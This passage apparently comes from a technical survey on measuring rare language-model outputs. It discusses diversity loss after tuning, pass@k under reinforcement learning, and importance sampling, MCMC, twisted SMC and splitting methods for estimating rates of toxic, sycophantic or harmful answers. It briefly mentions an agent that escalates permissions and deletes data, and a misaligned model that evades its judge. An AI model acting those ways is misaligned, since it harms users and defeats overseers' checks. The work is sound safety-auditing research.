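The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers gave several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Of the 37 different metaphors in the whole set, 26 appeared only in answers that gave several. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance whether to count metaphors from those answers, since excluding them would remove most of the rare ones.

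It's unclear whether people would do better, because neither study collected a usable set of human answers. The critique includes a small pilot, but its authors suspected that most of the paid participants had used a language model. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so most of the time may be copying them accurately.

In 2026 *CreativityNeuro* tested six models on a task that asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output. The models' choices also overlapped, with 19 words among the 30 most frequent for at least three models.

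### Base models and their tuned versions

The clearest way to see how tuning affects variety is to test the same model before and after each stage. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Verbalized Sampling* with Tulu-3, a family of open models whose developers released the intermediate versions. The models continued poems, and the diversity score was one minus the average similarity between answers.

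| Version of the 70-billion-parameter model | Diversity of poems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After training on example answers | 20.8% |
| After training on people's preferences | 10.8% |

Each stage roughly halved the score. Some of the first drop may be harmless, because a base model often goes off task, which makes its text more diverse. The second drop is harder to dismiss as harmless, since both versions follow instructions.

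*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), however, cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity and only preference training reduced it. For 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all the answers after tuning had the same meaning. Many of those questions have one right answer, though, so a single meaning isn't always a fault. The studies used different tasks and scores, which could explain why their results for the first stage differ.

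### The typicality-bias account

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace part of the loss to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters favour typical text even when it is no better, the score of an answer $x$ is its real quality plus a bonus for being probable under the base model $p$:

$$r(x)=r_{\text{true}}(x)+\alpha\log p(x)$$

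Inserting this into the formula for the best possible tuned model gives

$$q(x)\propto p(x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. With any positive $\alpha$, the more probable of two equally good answers gains. If $\alpha=\beta$, the exponent is 2, so odds of 9 to 1 between them become 81 to 1, and odds of 1,000 to 1 become a million to 1. The effect resembles sampling at a low temperature, but it is built into the model, and changing the settings won't fully undo it.

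A test for the bias used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

This supports a preference for typical text, but not necessarily a bias, because the clearer of two equally correct answers may also be the more probable one. The estimate also doesn't show how strongly real models sharpen. It uses the log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be inserted directly into the exponent.

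### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers at once, say five, each with a stated probability. The prompt can also ask for only answers with a probability below 10%. The idea is that if a request for one joke brings out the most typical joke, a request for a set of jokes might bring out a typical set, which is varied. In the experiments on poems, stories and jokes, this raised diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times the level of a direct request. On the Tulu model after preference training, it brought the diversity score from 10.8% back to about 30%.

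The list may matter more than the probabilities. Human judges rated how different pairs of answers were on a scale from 1 to 4:

| | One answer at a time | A list of five | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes but hardly any for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions to compare the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.4% of the possible answers for a small Llama model, compared with 89.3% for verbalized sampling. For GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% and verbalized sampling 77.6%.

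The stated probabilities don't measure how often the model gives each answer. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way, the average stated probabilities came close to the states' frequencies in a large body of training text. But when asked directly for a state, models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) cites other research in which models could describe a distribution accurately but failed to sample from it.

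A mode that appears under such a prompt has survived tuning, but finding it doesn't show how often it occurs under the original prompt. Suppose the toy model, when asked for five stories about different animals, always includes one about newts. Newts then appear in 20% of the listed stories, although the rate for a single request is still 0.01%. If the answer is short and the auditor has the model's weights, the auditor can calculate the answer's probability under the original prompt. Otherwise, the auditor has to estimate it by drawing more samples with that prompt.

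Milder rewording is even harder to interpret. When the critique of *Artificial Hivemind* prompted models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in rose from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. The most common idea's share of answers fell, but the share that the labelling model couldn't classify about doubled.

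### Success within *k* attempts

For problems with checkable answers, the mode of interest is "any correct solution". The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts (see the discussion of plain sampling for its estimator) shows which problems a model can solve at all within a given budget. Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose model A always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem in 5% of attempts. Model C is like A, except that it solves each of the remaining problems once in 10,000 attempts.

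| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 60% | 40.1% | 60.04% |
| 18 | 60% | 60.3% | 60.1% |
| 100 | 60% | 99.4% | 60.4% |
| 10,000 | 60% | practically 100% | 85.3% |

A and C are better for a user who wants one answer, but B can solve far more problems with 100 attempts. A and C look the same at 100 attempts, even though A can no longer solve the hard problems and C still solves them occasionally.

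### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can reach

Developers improve models at mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that pass an automatic check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models they started from, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The same happened on programming problems and questions about pictures.

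The researchers also followed one model through training. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its success within 256 attempts steadily declined. Less random sampling explained only part of this decline. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, it still fell short of the base model. Adding a weak KL penalty lowered success within 128 attempts. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts.

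We can't tell from averages like these whether the two models solve the same problems. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, with at least 1,024 attempts per question for the models below. "Lost" means the original model solved the question at least once and the trained one never did.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
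|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model has an even chance of solving a question within the budget, two runs of that model will disagree about it half the time. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses. It can't explain 48 gains against 175 losses, though it could easily produce 16 against 23. The evidence for narrowing is therefore strong for the smallest model in the table and weak for the last one. All five models could still solve at least 93% of the questions that their starting models could solve.

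Reinforcement learning can also widen the range of questions a model can answer. Of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. An earlier version of ProRL still outperformed its base model on three kinds of puzzle at the largest budgets shown. These results partly fit the argument, which Wu and colleagues attribute to other researchers, that narrowing occurs mainly in subjects the base model had already learned well. However, ProRL-1.5B-v2 also lost 113 questions outside mathematics. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on problems in a planned order (a curriculum) can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

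Further training doesn't always cause this narrowing. Wu and colleagues trained one base model in two ways on the same problems. Training on example solutions didn't reduce the number of questions the model solved within 256 attempts on any of six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four and raised it on two.

### Lucky guesses

Checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish a solution from a guess. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that both studies used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and almost always in 8,192 attempts. Models' wrong answers aren't uniformly random, but a base model's answers are more scattered than a trained model's, so it could gain more from luck. Wu and colleagues report that a base model solved 93.3% of the 2024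 problems within 8,192 attempts, against 83.3% for the trained model. The difference is three problems out of 30, and guessing is a serious concern with that many attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them on the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six, leaving out one unclear case. The base model therefore didn't benefit more from lucky guesses in these samples, although the AIME sample is tiny. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program must pass a series of tests and a guess is unlikely to pass them all.

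### Lost modes and rarer ones

If a trained model catches up with its base model in the share of questions solved as attempts increase, the solutions have only become rarer. A gap that stays open or widens suggests that training has removed some solutions, though the gap may close with more attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of the questions with one attempt, and the base model solved 4%. After 1,024 attempts, the base model had solved 40% and ProRL 30%. By the rule of three, ProRL's success rate on each question it never solved could still be as high as about 0.3%.

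When a trained model never solves a question, how strongly this suggests a decline depends on how often the base model solved it. If the base model solved it once in 1,024 attempts and the trained model never did, their success rates may be identical, since a model that averages one success per 1,024 attempts gets none 37% of the time. If the base model solved it ten times, the trained model's lack of successes is strong evidence that its success rate fell, though not that it fell to zero.

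Token probabilities are of limited help. Wu and colleagues calculated how probable each model found solutions written by stronger models. On lost AIME questions, the average uncertainty per token rose from the equivalent of 1.70 equally likely choices to 2.12 for one set of solutions. Over 1,000 tokens, that increase makes a particular text about $10^{96}$ times less probable. But a correct solution can take many other forms, and the trained model may have shifted to some of them.

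A lower count of distinct answers in a sample of ten is much weaker evidence. It shows that the common answers have become more frequent, but is almost no help in telling whether any rare one has disappeared.

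## Sampling from an altered model and correcting the count

The toy model writes about a newt once in 10,000 stories. Estimating that rate with a relative error of 9% by plain sampling takes 1.25 million stories, but an auditor who can alter the model may need only 500. In this method, called importance sampling, the auditor draws stories from a version that writes about newts far more often, then uses the two versions' probabilities to work out how often the original would have written the same stories.

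### Deriving the correction

Let $p(x)$ be the original model's probability of output $x$, and $q(x)$ the altered version's. The altered version's distribution is called the proposal distribution, or proposal for short. The rate of a mode $A$ is the sum of $p(x)$ over its outputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by $q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$P(A)=\sum_{x\in A}p(x)=\sum_{x\in A}q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

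The last expression is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal, in which each hit counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ and every other output counts as zero. The ratio is the importance weight, $w(x)$. With $n$ outputs drawn from the proposal, the estimate is

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{hits}}w(x_i)$$

The corrected estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every output in the mode that the original can. Truncating the proposal can break this condition by making some hits impossible, so the auditor should sample it without truncation. The original's probabilities must still reflect the sampling settings under audit. The prompt is fixed here, but the same correction also works for randomly drawn prompts, a use that *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* credits to Wu and Hilton.

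Suppose the altered toy model writes about a newt 20% of the time and makes every newt story 2,000 times more probable than the original does. Each newt story then has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. A sample of 500 stories should contain about 100 of them, and $100\times0.0005/500$ gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Because all the hits have the same weight, the only uncertainty is how many there are. If $r$ is the proposal's rate, the relative error is

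$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{nr}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8}{500\times0.2}}\approx 8.9\%$$

The ideal proposal would produce only hits, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal $P(A)$, so a single output would give the exact answer. The auditor cannot build this proposal directly, because that requires knowing $P(A)$, the probability to be estimated.

Real weights vary, and they vary more for long texts, because a text's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the proposal makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, the text's weight is about 1/17,000. Small random differences between the two models also build up. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then it takes about seven weighted hits to match one equally weighted hit at 200 tokens, and about 3,000 at 800 tokens.

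### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

Both sums run over the hits. With equal weights, the result is the number of hits, 100 in the example. If one of the 100 hits had a weight 100 times that of the others, the result would be only about 4. The relative error of the estimate is roughly $\sqrt{1/n_{\text{eff}}-1/n}$, which is again 8.9% for equal weights.

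Some programs calculate the effective sample size over all the outputs, which is misleading for a rare mode. In the example it would be about 400, because the dog, cat, horse and otter stories all have weights of about 1.25. It would be at least as high if the sample contained only three newt stories.

### A form of the mode that the proposal seldom produces

Now suppose half of the original model's newt stories call the animal an eft (a young newt) and never use the word "newt". The altered model is much more likely to use the word "newt", but it writes an eft story only once in 100,000 samples.

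| | Stories that say "newt" | Stories that say "eft" |
|---|---|---|
| Original's rate | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Proposal's rate | 20% | 0.001% |
| Weight of each story | 0.00025 | 5 |
| Expected number in 500 samples | 100 | 0.005 |

About 99.5% of samples of 500 contain no eft story and give an estimate of about 0.005%, half the true rate. The effective sample size is still about 100 in these samples, and the calculated error is still 9%. In the remaining 0.5% of samples, one eft story adds $5/500$, or 1%, to the estimate, making it about 100 times too high. The errors cancel over many audits, but each audit of this size gives a wrong estimate.

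A formula in Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separates the two sources of error. For a true rate $P$,

$$\text{variance}=\frac{P^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

The first term reflects the scarcity of hits, and the second reflects uneven weights, with $\chi^2$ measuring how differently the original and the proposal divide their probability among the hits. In the eft example, the first term is 4 and the second is about 25,000. A relative error of 9% would therefore require about 3.1 million samples, two and a half times as many as plain sampling needs. However, an auditor whose sample contains no eft stories would calculate the second term as zero.

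Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a small simulation, in which most batches missed the neglected part of the mode and severely underestimated $\chi^2$. They warn that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". Other checks help, but each can miss some problems.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses in the eft example |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size of the hits | A few hits that dominate the estimate | Eft stories, unless one is in the sample |
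| Average weight of all outputs, which should be near 1 | Errors in the probabilities, or a proposal far from the original's ordinary outputs | The absence of eft stories, which lowers the average by only 0.00005 |
| More runs with the same proposal | Unstable estimates | Twenty runs of 500 all lack eft stories about 90% of the time, so they agree |
| A second proposal, built differently | Forms that only one proposal produces | Eft stories, if both proposals neglect them |
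| A count from plain sampling | Large errors in the rates of fairly common modes | 10,000 stories contain about one hit, too few to tell 0.005% from 0.01% |
| Weights of genuine hits from the original | Forms that the proposal neglects | Eft stories, if all the genuine hits happen to say "newt" |

The last check is the most direct. Each genuine hit has a 50% chance of being an eft story, which would be hard to overlook because its weight is 20,000 times that of the others. Five genuine hits would include at least one eft story 97% of the time. Finding five takes about 50,000 plain samples, far fewer than the 1.25 million needed for a good plain estimate. But for a mode with a rate of one in a billion, finding even one genuine hit is infeasible.

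### A steered model as the proposal

Angell and colleagues build their proposals by steering, which means shifting a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, so that the behaviour under study becomes more frequent. Stronger steering produces more hits but takes the altered model further from the original, which makes the weights more uneven. Two adjustments keep the models closer together:

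- Mixing takes a weighted average of the two models' probabilities at each token.
- Switching lets the altered model write only the opening, after which the original finishes the answer. The ratio for every later token is 1, so only the opening affects the weight.

Mixing also limits how large a weight can get. If a share $\alpha$ of each token's probability comes from the original model, the ratio for one token is at most $1/\alpha$ and the weight after $t$ tokens is at most $(1/\alpha)^t$. With equal shares and a switch to the original model after five tokens, the limit is 32. Without the switch, the limit for a 200-token answer is about $10^{60}$, which is too large to be useful in practice.

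The strength of the steering, the share and the switching point all have to be chosen, and the researchers do this with the cross-entropy method. They draw answers from an assortment of candidate proposals, keep those that the judge flags, and weight them back to the original model. The best candidate is the one that maximises

$$\sum_{\text{hits}}w(x_i)\log q(x_i)$$

The chosen proposal gives the highest weighted log probability to the harmful answers already found. Choosing it this way minimises the forward KL divergence from the ideal proposal, which in theory heavily penalises a candidate for giving too little probability to any form of the mode. In practice, the sum includes only forms that appeared in the assortment, so a form that all the candidates rarely produce doesn't affect the choice. The method saves effort because it scores every candidate on the same answers. The researchers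 used a tenth of the requests to choose one proposal per model, then applied that proposal to all the requests.

To test the method, Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 weighted answers per request with the 10,000-answer counts described under plain sampling. Most of the estimates were close to the counts. They report that importance sampling matched the counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. On every model, the chosen proposal also had a lower mean squared error than proposals with other steering strengths.

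A second experiment used harmless but leading questions, 20 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for hallucination (inventing facts). One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination in these tests.

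These results are good evidence for moderately rare behaviour, but they can't show much about rates below 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out requests with no harmful answers among the 10,000, about 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. Requests with one harmful answer in 10,000 stayed in, but a rate based on a single hit is so uncertain that even close agreement with it is weak evidence.

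Some published estimates are far too low to check against the counts, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. The true rate may be that low, or the proposal may have produced only harmful answers that Phi-4 would almost never write and missed more natural ones.

Errors in judging outputs also distort the estimate more than they do in plain sampling. In the toy example with equal weights, each genuine hit has a weight of 0.0005, but a dog story has a weight of 1.25. If the detector mistakes one dog story for a newt story, that story adds as much to the estimate as 2,500 genuine hits and makes it about 26 times too high. A person can catch such errors with little effort by reading the hits with the largest weights first.

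Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs access to the model's weights, that judges make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model might misbehave in ways a judge wouldn't notice. They chose prompts on which failures were common enough to check by plain sampling. Because their computing power was limited, they also tested only single-turn requests, on models that are small by current standards and don't write out their reasoning first. They describe how to extend the formula to longer exchanges by multiplying the ratios for every turn and simulating the user's replies. Longer outputs would probably make the weights on the samples more uneven, as in the 800-token example.

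### Rewriting texts towards a rare property

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a numerical score $s(x)$ instead of a steered model. They define a tilted distribution, which favours outputs with high scores:

$$p_\lambda(x)=\frac{1}{Z(\lambda)}\,p(x)\,e^{\lambda s(x)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the tilt, and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula has the same form as the one for the best possible tuned model, with the score in place of the reward. A negative $\lambda$ favours low scores.

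The researchers can't draw from this distribution directly, so they use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reaches it through a long series of small changes:

1. Start with a text from the original model.
2. Cut it at a random point and let the original model write a new ending.
3. Keep the new text if it scores higher. If it scores lower, keep it with probability $e^{\lambda(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})}$, and otherwise return to the old text.
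4. Repeat many times.

At $\lambda=0.5$, for example, a new text that scores 2 points lower has a 37% chance of replacing the old one. In the long run, the chain visits each text in proportion to its tilted probability. The original model's probabilities cancel out of the rule in step 3, so running the chain requires only texts and scores. An auditor could therefore run it through an interface that lets them supply the beginning of a reply.

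The test model was TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. The researchers had it continue one fixed opening for 100 tokens and scored each continuation with a standard readability index based on word and sentence length. Hard-to-read text is a rare failure for a model meant to write for children. They ran chains at ten tilt strengths in each direction, added 200,000 plain samples, and combined all the samples by importance sampling. The correction requires $Z(\lambda)$ for each tilt, and they estimated these values together by solving a set of equations.

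The tilted method needed about 8 million completions, or over 400 million tokens, for one prompt and one property. With about the same number of tokens, plain sampling found few or no examples of the most extreme scores, while the tilted method could estimate probability densities several orders of magnitude lower. Many of the hard-to-read texts it found were highly repetitive, not the complicated prose an auditor might expect. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave such texts a surprisingly high probability.

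The estimates for the extremes are rough. Doubling the number of steps changed some of them by about their full value, although Dorman and colleagues think they are probably of the right order of magnitude. Strongly tilted chains often got stuck in repetitive texts, because almost any new ending scored lower. The researchers discarded the first tenth of each chain and all samples from tilts at which parallel chains disagreed too much. They also checked that neighbouring tilts produced overlapping sets of texts. None of these checks would reveal a form of the mode that every chain had missed.

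A yes-or-no detector can't guide the chain because it gives every miss the same score. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chain would therefore find its first hit about as slowly as plain sampling does. The researchers recommend tilting towards a smoother property that tends to accompany the mode, such as the number of suspicious words. Yang and colleagues, who propose a rival method, report that in their tests the chain found no hits for events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

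### Learning which openings lead to a hit

An auditor can steer the search while the texts are being written, instead of rewriting finished ones. Sequential Monte Carlo generates many texts in parallel and weights each partial text after every token, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* also concentrates sampling on promising openings, but it always samples from the original model.

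An opening may give no obvious sign of how the text will end. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, therefore train a second network, the twist function, to predict it. For a yes-or-no mode, the best possible twist function is proportional to the chance that the original model will turn the partial text $x_{1:t}$ into a hit:

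$$\psi_t(x_{1:t})\propto P(A\mid x_{1:t})$$

If one opening leads to a newt story 2% of the time and another 0.001% of the time, a perfect twist function favours the first by 2,000 to 1. Multiplying the original model's next-token probabilities by the twist function and rescaling them gives a proposal. A perfect twist function gives the ideal proposal, which produces only hits, all with the same weight. An imperfect one still gives an estimate that is correct on average, but the proposal may produce some forms of the mode too rarely.

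The researchers tested this on another small TinyStories model by estimating how often it wrote a story that a classifier considered more than 99% likely to be toxic. Plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of stories to find one example. With the original model as the proposal, copying and dropping partial texts eventually gave an accurate estimate. The twist-based proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer texts in parallel, and copying and dropping then did not improve the estimate further.

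Zhao and colleagues check accuracy by calculating a lower and an upper bound on the logarithm of the rate. The lower bound is the average log estimate from ordinary runs, and the upper bound is the average from runs that include one genuine hit from the original model. If the two bounds are close, the estimate is reliable. In the eft example, simple importance sampling with 500 samples would give average bounds equivalent to about 0.005% and 0.07%. This fourteenfold gap would reveal the problem, provided the genuine hits used for the upper bound included some eft stories.

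### Training the altered model without examples

Both the steering method and the twist functions learn from hits, which are hard to find when the mode is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model on a substitute signal that rises as the mode becomes more likely. They penalize the copy for concentrating on a few easily found forms.

A signal that is too broad is better than one that is too narrow. Suppose the failure mode is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. A signal that rewards any delete command is too broad because it also favours attempts made without the permissions, but these only waste samples. A signal that is too narrow may leave out some of the ways the failure can happen, and the penalty cannot restore them.

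The paper tests the method on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events whose probabilities could be established independently. Some were as rare as one in a billion. For events that depend on particular tokens appearing, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation spent on training. On the smaller model, estimates from 128 samples had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude for events rarer than one in ten million. This means that for a typical event, about 95% of estimates were within a factor of 16 of the true probability. These estimates are rough, but 128 plain samples would almost always contain no instance of the event. Whether the method works as well on behaviour that only a judge can recognise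 has not been tested.

### Costs, and what happens when the definition changes

| Method | What it costs | If the auditor later widens the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Steered model | Access to the weights, examples for steering, a search for a good proposal, and two models' probabilities for each answer | Judge the stored answers again and repeat the choice of proposal; new forms may need different steering |
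| Tilted Markov chain | Millions of completions per prompt in the published test, and a score that changes gradually | Recount the stored texts if the wider mode still tends to accompany the score; otherwise choose a new score |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Training a twist function, access to token probabilities, and genuine hits for the upper bound | Train the twist function again |
| Copy trained on a substitute signal | Training for each event, and a signal that covers every important form | Choose a broader signal and train again |

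With plain sampling, an auditor who widens the definition can recount the stored outputs. Recounting weighted samples is also correct on average, but the proposal was chosen for the old definition. Suppose the auditor with 500 stories from the newt-heavy model decides to count otters too, which raises the true rate from 0.01% to 0.1%. The altered model writes about otters only 0.072% of the time, so about 70% of 500-story samples contain no otters. The estimate then stays near 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate, with an effective sample size of about 100. A single otter story would raise the estimate to about 0.26%. The auditor therefore needs a new sample from a proposal that often produces stories about both animals.

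## Splitting samples midway and extrapolating from activations

An auditor who worries that an altered model will neglect some form of the mode can instead use splitting, which leaves the model unchanged and spends more of the sampling on texts that are heading towards a hit. The auditor divides the path to a rare output into stages and pauses every text at the end of each stage. The auditor then drops the texts that have not passed the stage and has the model continue several copies of each text that has.

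Suppose that every newt story passes through four stages: the text mentions a pond, then an animal living in it, then an amphibian, and finally a newt. The rate of newt stories is the product of the chances of passing each stage:

$$P(A)=\prod_{k=1}^{4}P(\text{pass stage }k\mid\text{passed stage }k-1)$$

If one text in ten passes each stage, the rate is 1 in 10,000, as in the toy model. With 1,000 texts per stage, about 100 pass the first. The auditor copies each of them about ten times to get back to 1,000, and the model continues every copy independently. The estimate is the product of the four observed shares. Each share has a relative error of

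$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9}{1{,}000\times0.1}}\approx9.5\%$$

The squares of the errors add, so the estimate has a relative error of about 19%. An estimate from a plain sample of 4,000 stories has a relative error of about 158%, because the sample contains only 0.4 newt stories on average. Plain sampling would need about 275,000 stories to reach 19%.

That figure is a best case, because it assumes that all the texts that pass a stage are equally likely to lead to a newt. If only one in 100 of the openings that pass the first stage could lead to a newt, about 37% of runs would contain no such opening. Those runs would give an estimate of zero, however many copies the auditor made of the other openings. The first stage would also discard any newt story that never mentions a pond, which makes the estimate too low on average.

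### Weighted Ensemble

Weighted Ensemble, a version of splitting from 1996, was designed for simulating how proteins bind to each other. It avoids the loss of whole groups of texts by keeping some from every group and giving each text a weight. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models:

1. Start with $N$ empty texts, each with a weight of $1/N$.
2. Propagate: the original model continues every text by a fixed number of tokens. The weights stay the same.
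3. Bin: group the texts by some feature that may indicate how likely they are to end as hits.
4. Resample: give every occupied bin about the same number of places, and fill them by drawing texts from that bin at random, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Sparse bins gain copies and crowded bins lose texts.
5. Carry the weights: divide each bin's total weight equally among its new texts.
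6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the last checkpoint, let the model finish the texts, and add up the weights of the hits.

For example, suppose ten of 1,000 partial stories are set in a marsh when they reach the only checkpoint. Each marsh story has a 1% chance of becoming a newt story, and the others have no chance. The ten marsh stories have a total weight of 0.01. Resampling turns them into 500 stories, each with a weight of 0.00002, and about five of these become newt stories. Their weights add up to 0.0001, which is the correct rate. The relative error is about 56%, compared with 316% for 1,000 plain stories.

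### Why any bins give the right average

The estimate is correct on average whatever bins the auditor chooses. The proof uses the sum, over all partial texts, of each text's weight times its chance of ending as a hit. At the start, every text is empty and its chance is $P(A)$, so the sum is $P(A)$.

Propagation can raise or lower a text's chance, but the average over all possible continuations is the chance it had before. Resampling also leaves the sum unchanged on average. If a text has weight $w$ in a bin with total weight $W$ and $n$ places, it receives $nw/W$ copies on average, each with weight $W/n$. The expected weight of its copies is therefore

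$$\frac{nw}{W}\times\frac{W}{n}=w$$

At the end, every chance is either 1 or 0, so the sum is the total weight of the hits. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for any number of texts, and even if the auditor changes the bins during the run, as long as each choice depends only on what has happened so far.

The bins do affect the variance. For a large number of texts $N$, one checkpoint adds about $C/N$ to the variance of the estimate, where

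$$C=\sum_b\frac{\pi_b^2}{\alpha_b}\,H_b$$

Bin $b$ has a share $\pi_b$ of the model's probability and a share $\alpha_b$ of the places. $H_b$ measures how much the chance of a hit will vary at the next checkpoint among texts now in the bin. Grouping texts with similar prospects keeps $H_b$ small. The feature only has to separate promising texts from unpromising ones; it doesn't have to predict the chance of a hit accurately.

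A useless division is worse than no division. Suppose the auditor puts 1% of the probability into its own bin, but those texts are no more promising than the rest. Half the places then go to that 1%, and $C$ almost doubles. If each bin gets equal places, doubling the number of bins helps only if it cuts the sum of $\pi_b^2H_b$ by more than half.

### Forty runs on toxic stories

Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a larger version of TinyStories-8M. One prompt began a story about a girl who finds an old cabinet, and a hit was a continuation that a classifier scored as highly toxic. They estimated the hit rate at $1.24\times10^{-5}$ from a plain sample of about a million stories. Each run of the competing methods used 14,336 samples, and the paper reports results over 40 runs.

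They tried several features for the bins. The toxicity score is not very informative when a story has barely begun, so their hybrid version automatically clusters early texts by the model's internal activations and switches to the toxicity score at a later checkpoint.

The table compares the hybrid version that had the largest gain to simpler bins and to two methods from the previous section, twisted sequential Monte Carlo (Twisted SMC) and the steered-model method of Angell and colleagues (LMTailRisk). The gain is the number of plain samples that would give the same variance as one of the method's samples. The paper reports gains only for Weighted Ensemble, and the values for the other two methods come from applying the paper's formula to the spreads it reports.

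| Method | Average estimate | Spread between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, hybrid bins | $1.29\times10^{-5}$ | $2.00\times10^{-5}$ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score only | $1.86\times10^{-5}$ | $4.79\times10^{-5}$ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | $2.14\times10^{-5}$ | $7.00\times10^{-5}$ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
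| Twisted SMC | $1.37\times10^{-5}$ | $4.31\times10^{-5}$ | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| LMTailRisk | $1.67\times10^{-5}$ | $3.72\times10^{-5}$ | 10.9% | 0.62 |

The best of several hybrid versions has a gain of about 2.2, which makes its 14,336 samples worth about 31,000 plain ones. This is useful but modest. Another hybrid version has a gain of only 1.01. The other rows all have gains below 1, so plain sampling would have had lower variance.

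Liu and colleagues emphasise how close the average estimates are to the reference. The hybrid version was off by 4.2%, Twisted SMC by 10.5% and LMTailRisk by 34.7%. But these are errors of averages over all runs, and an auditor would normally have only one run. A single run of the hybrid version has a relative error of about 161%, compared with 237% for a plain sample of the same size. The reference also rests on only 13 hits, so its own relative error is about 28%, and differences of a few percentage points between methods are not meaningful.

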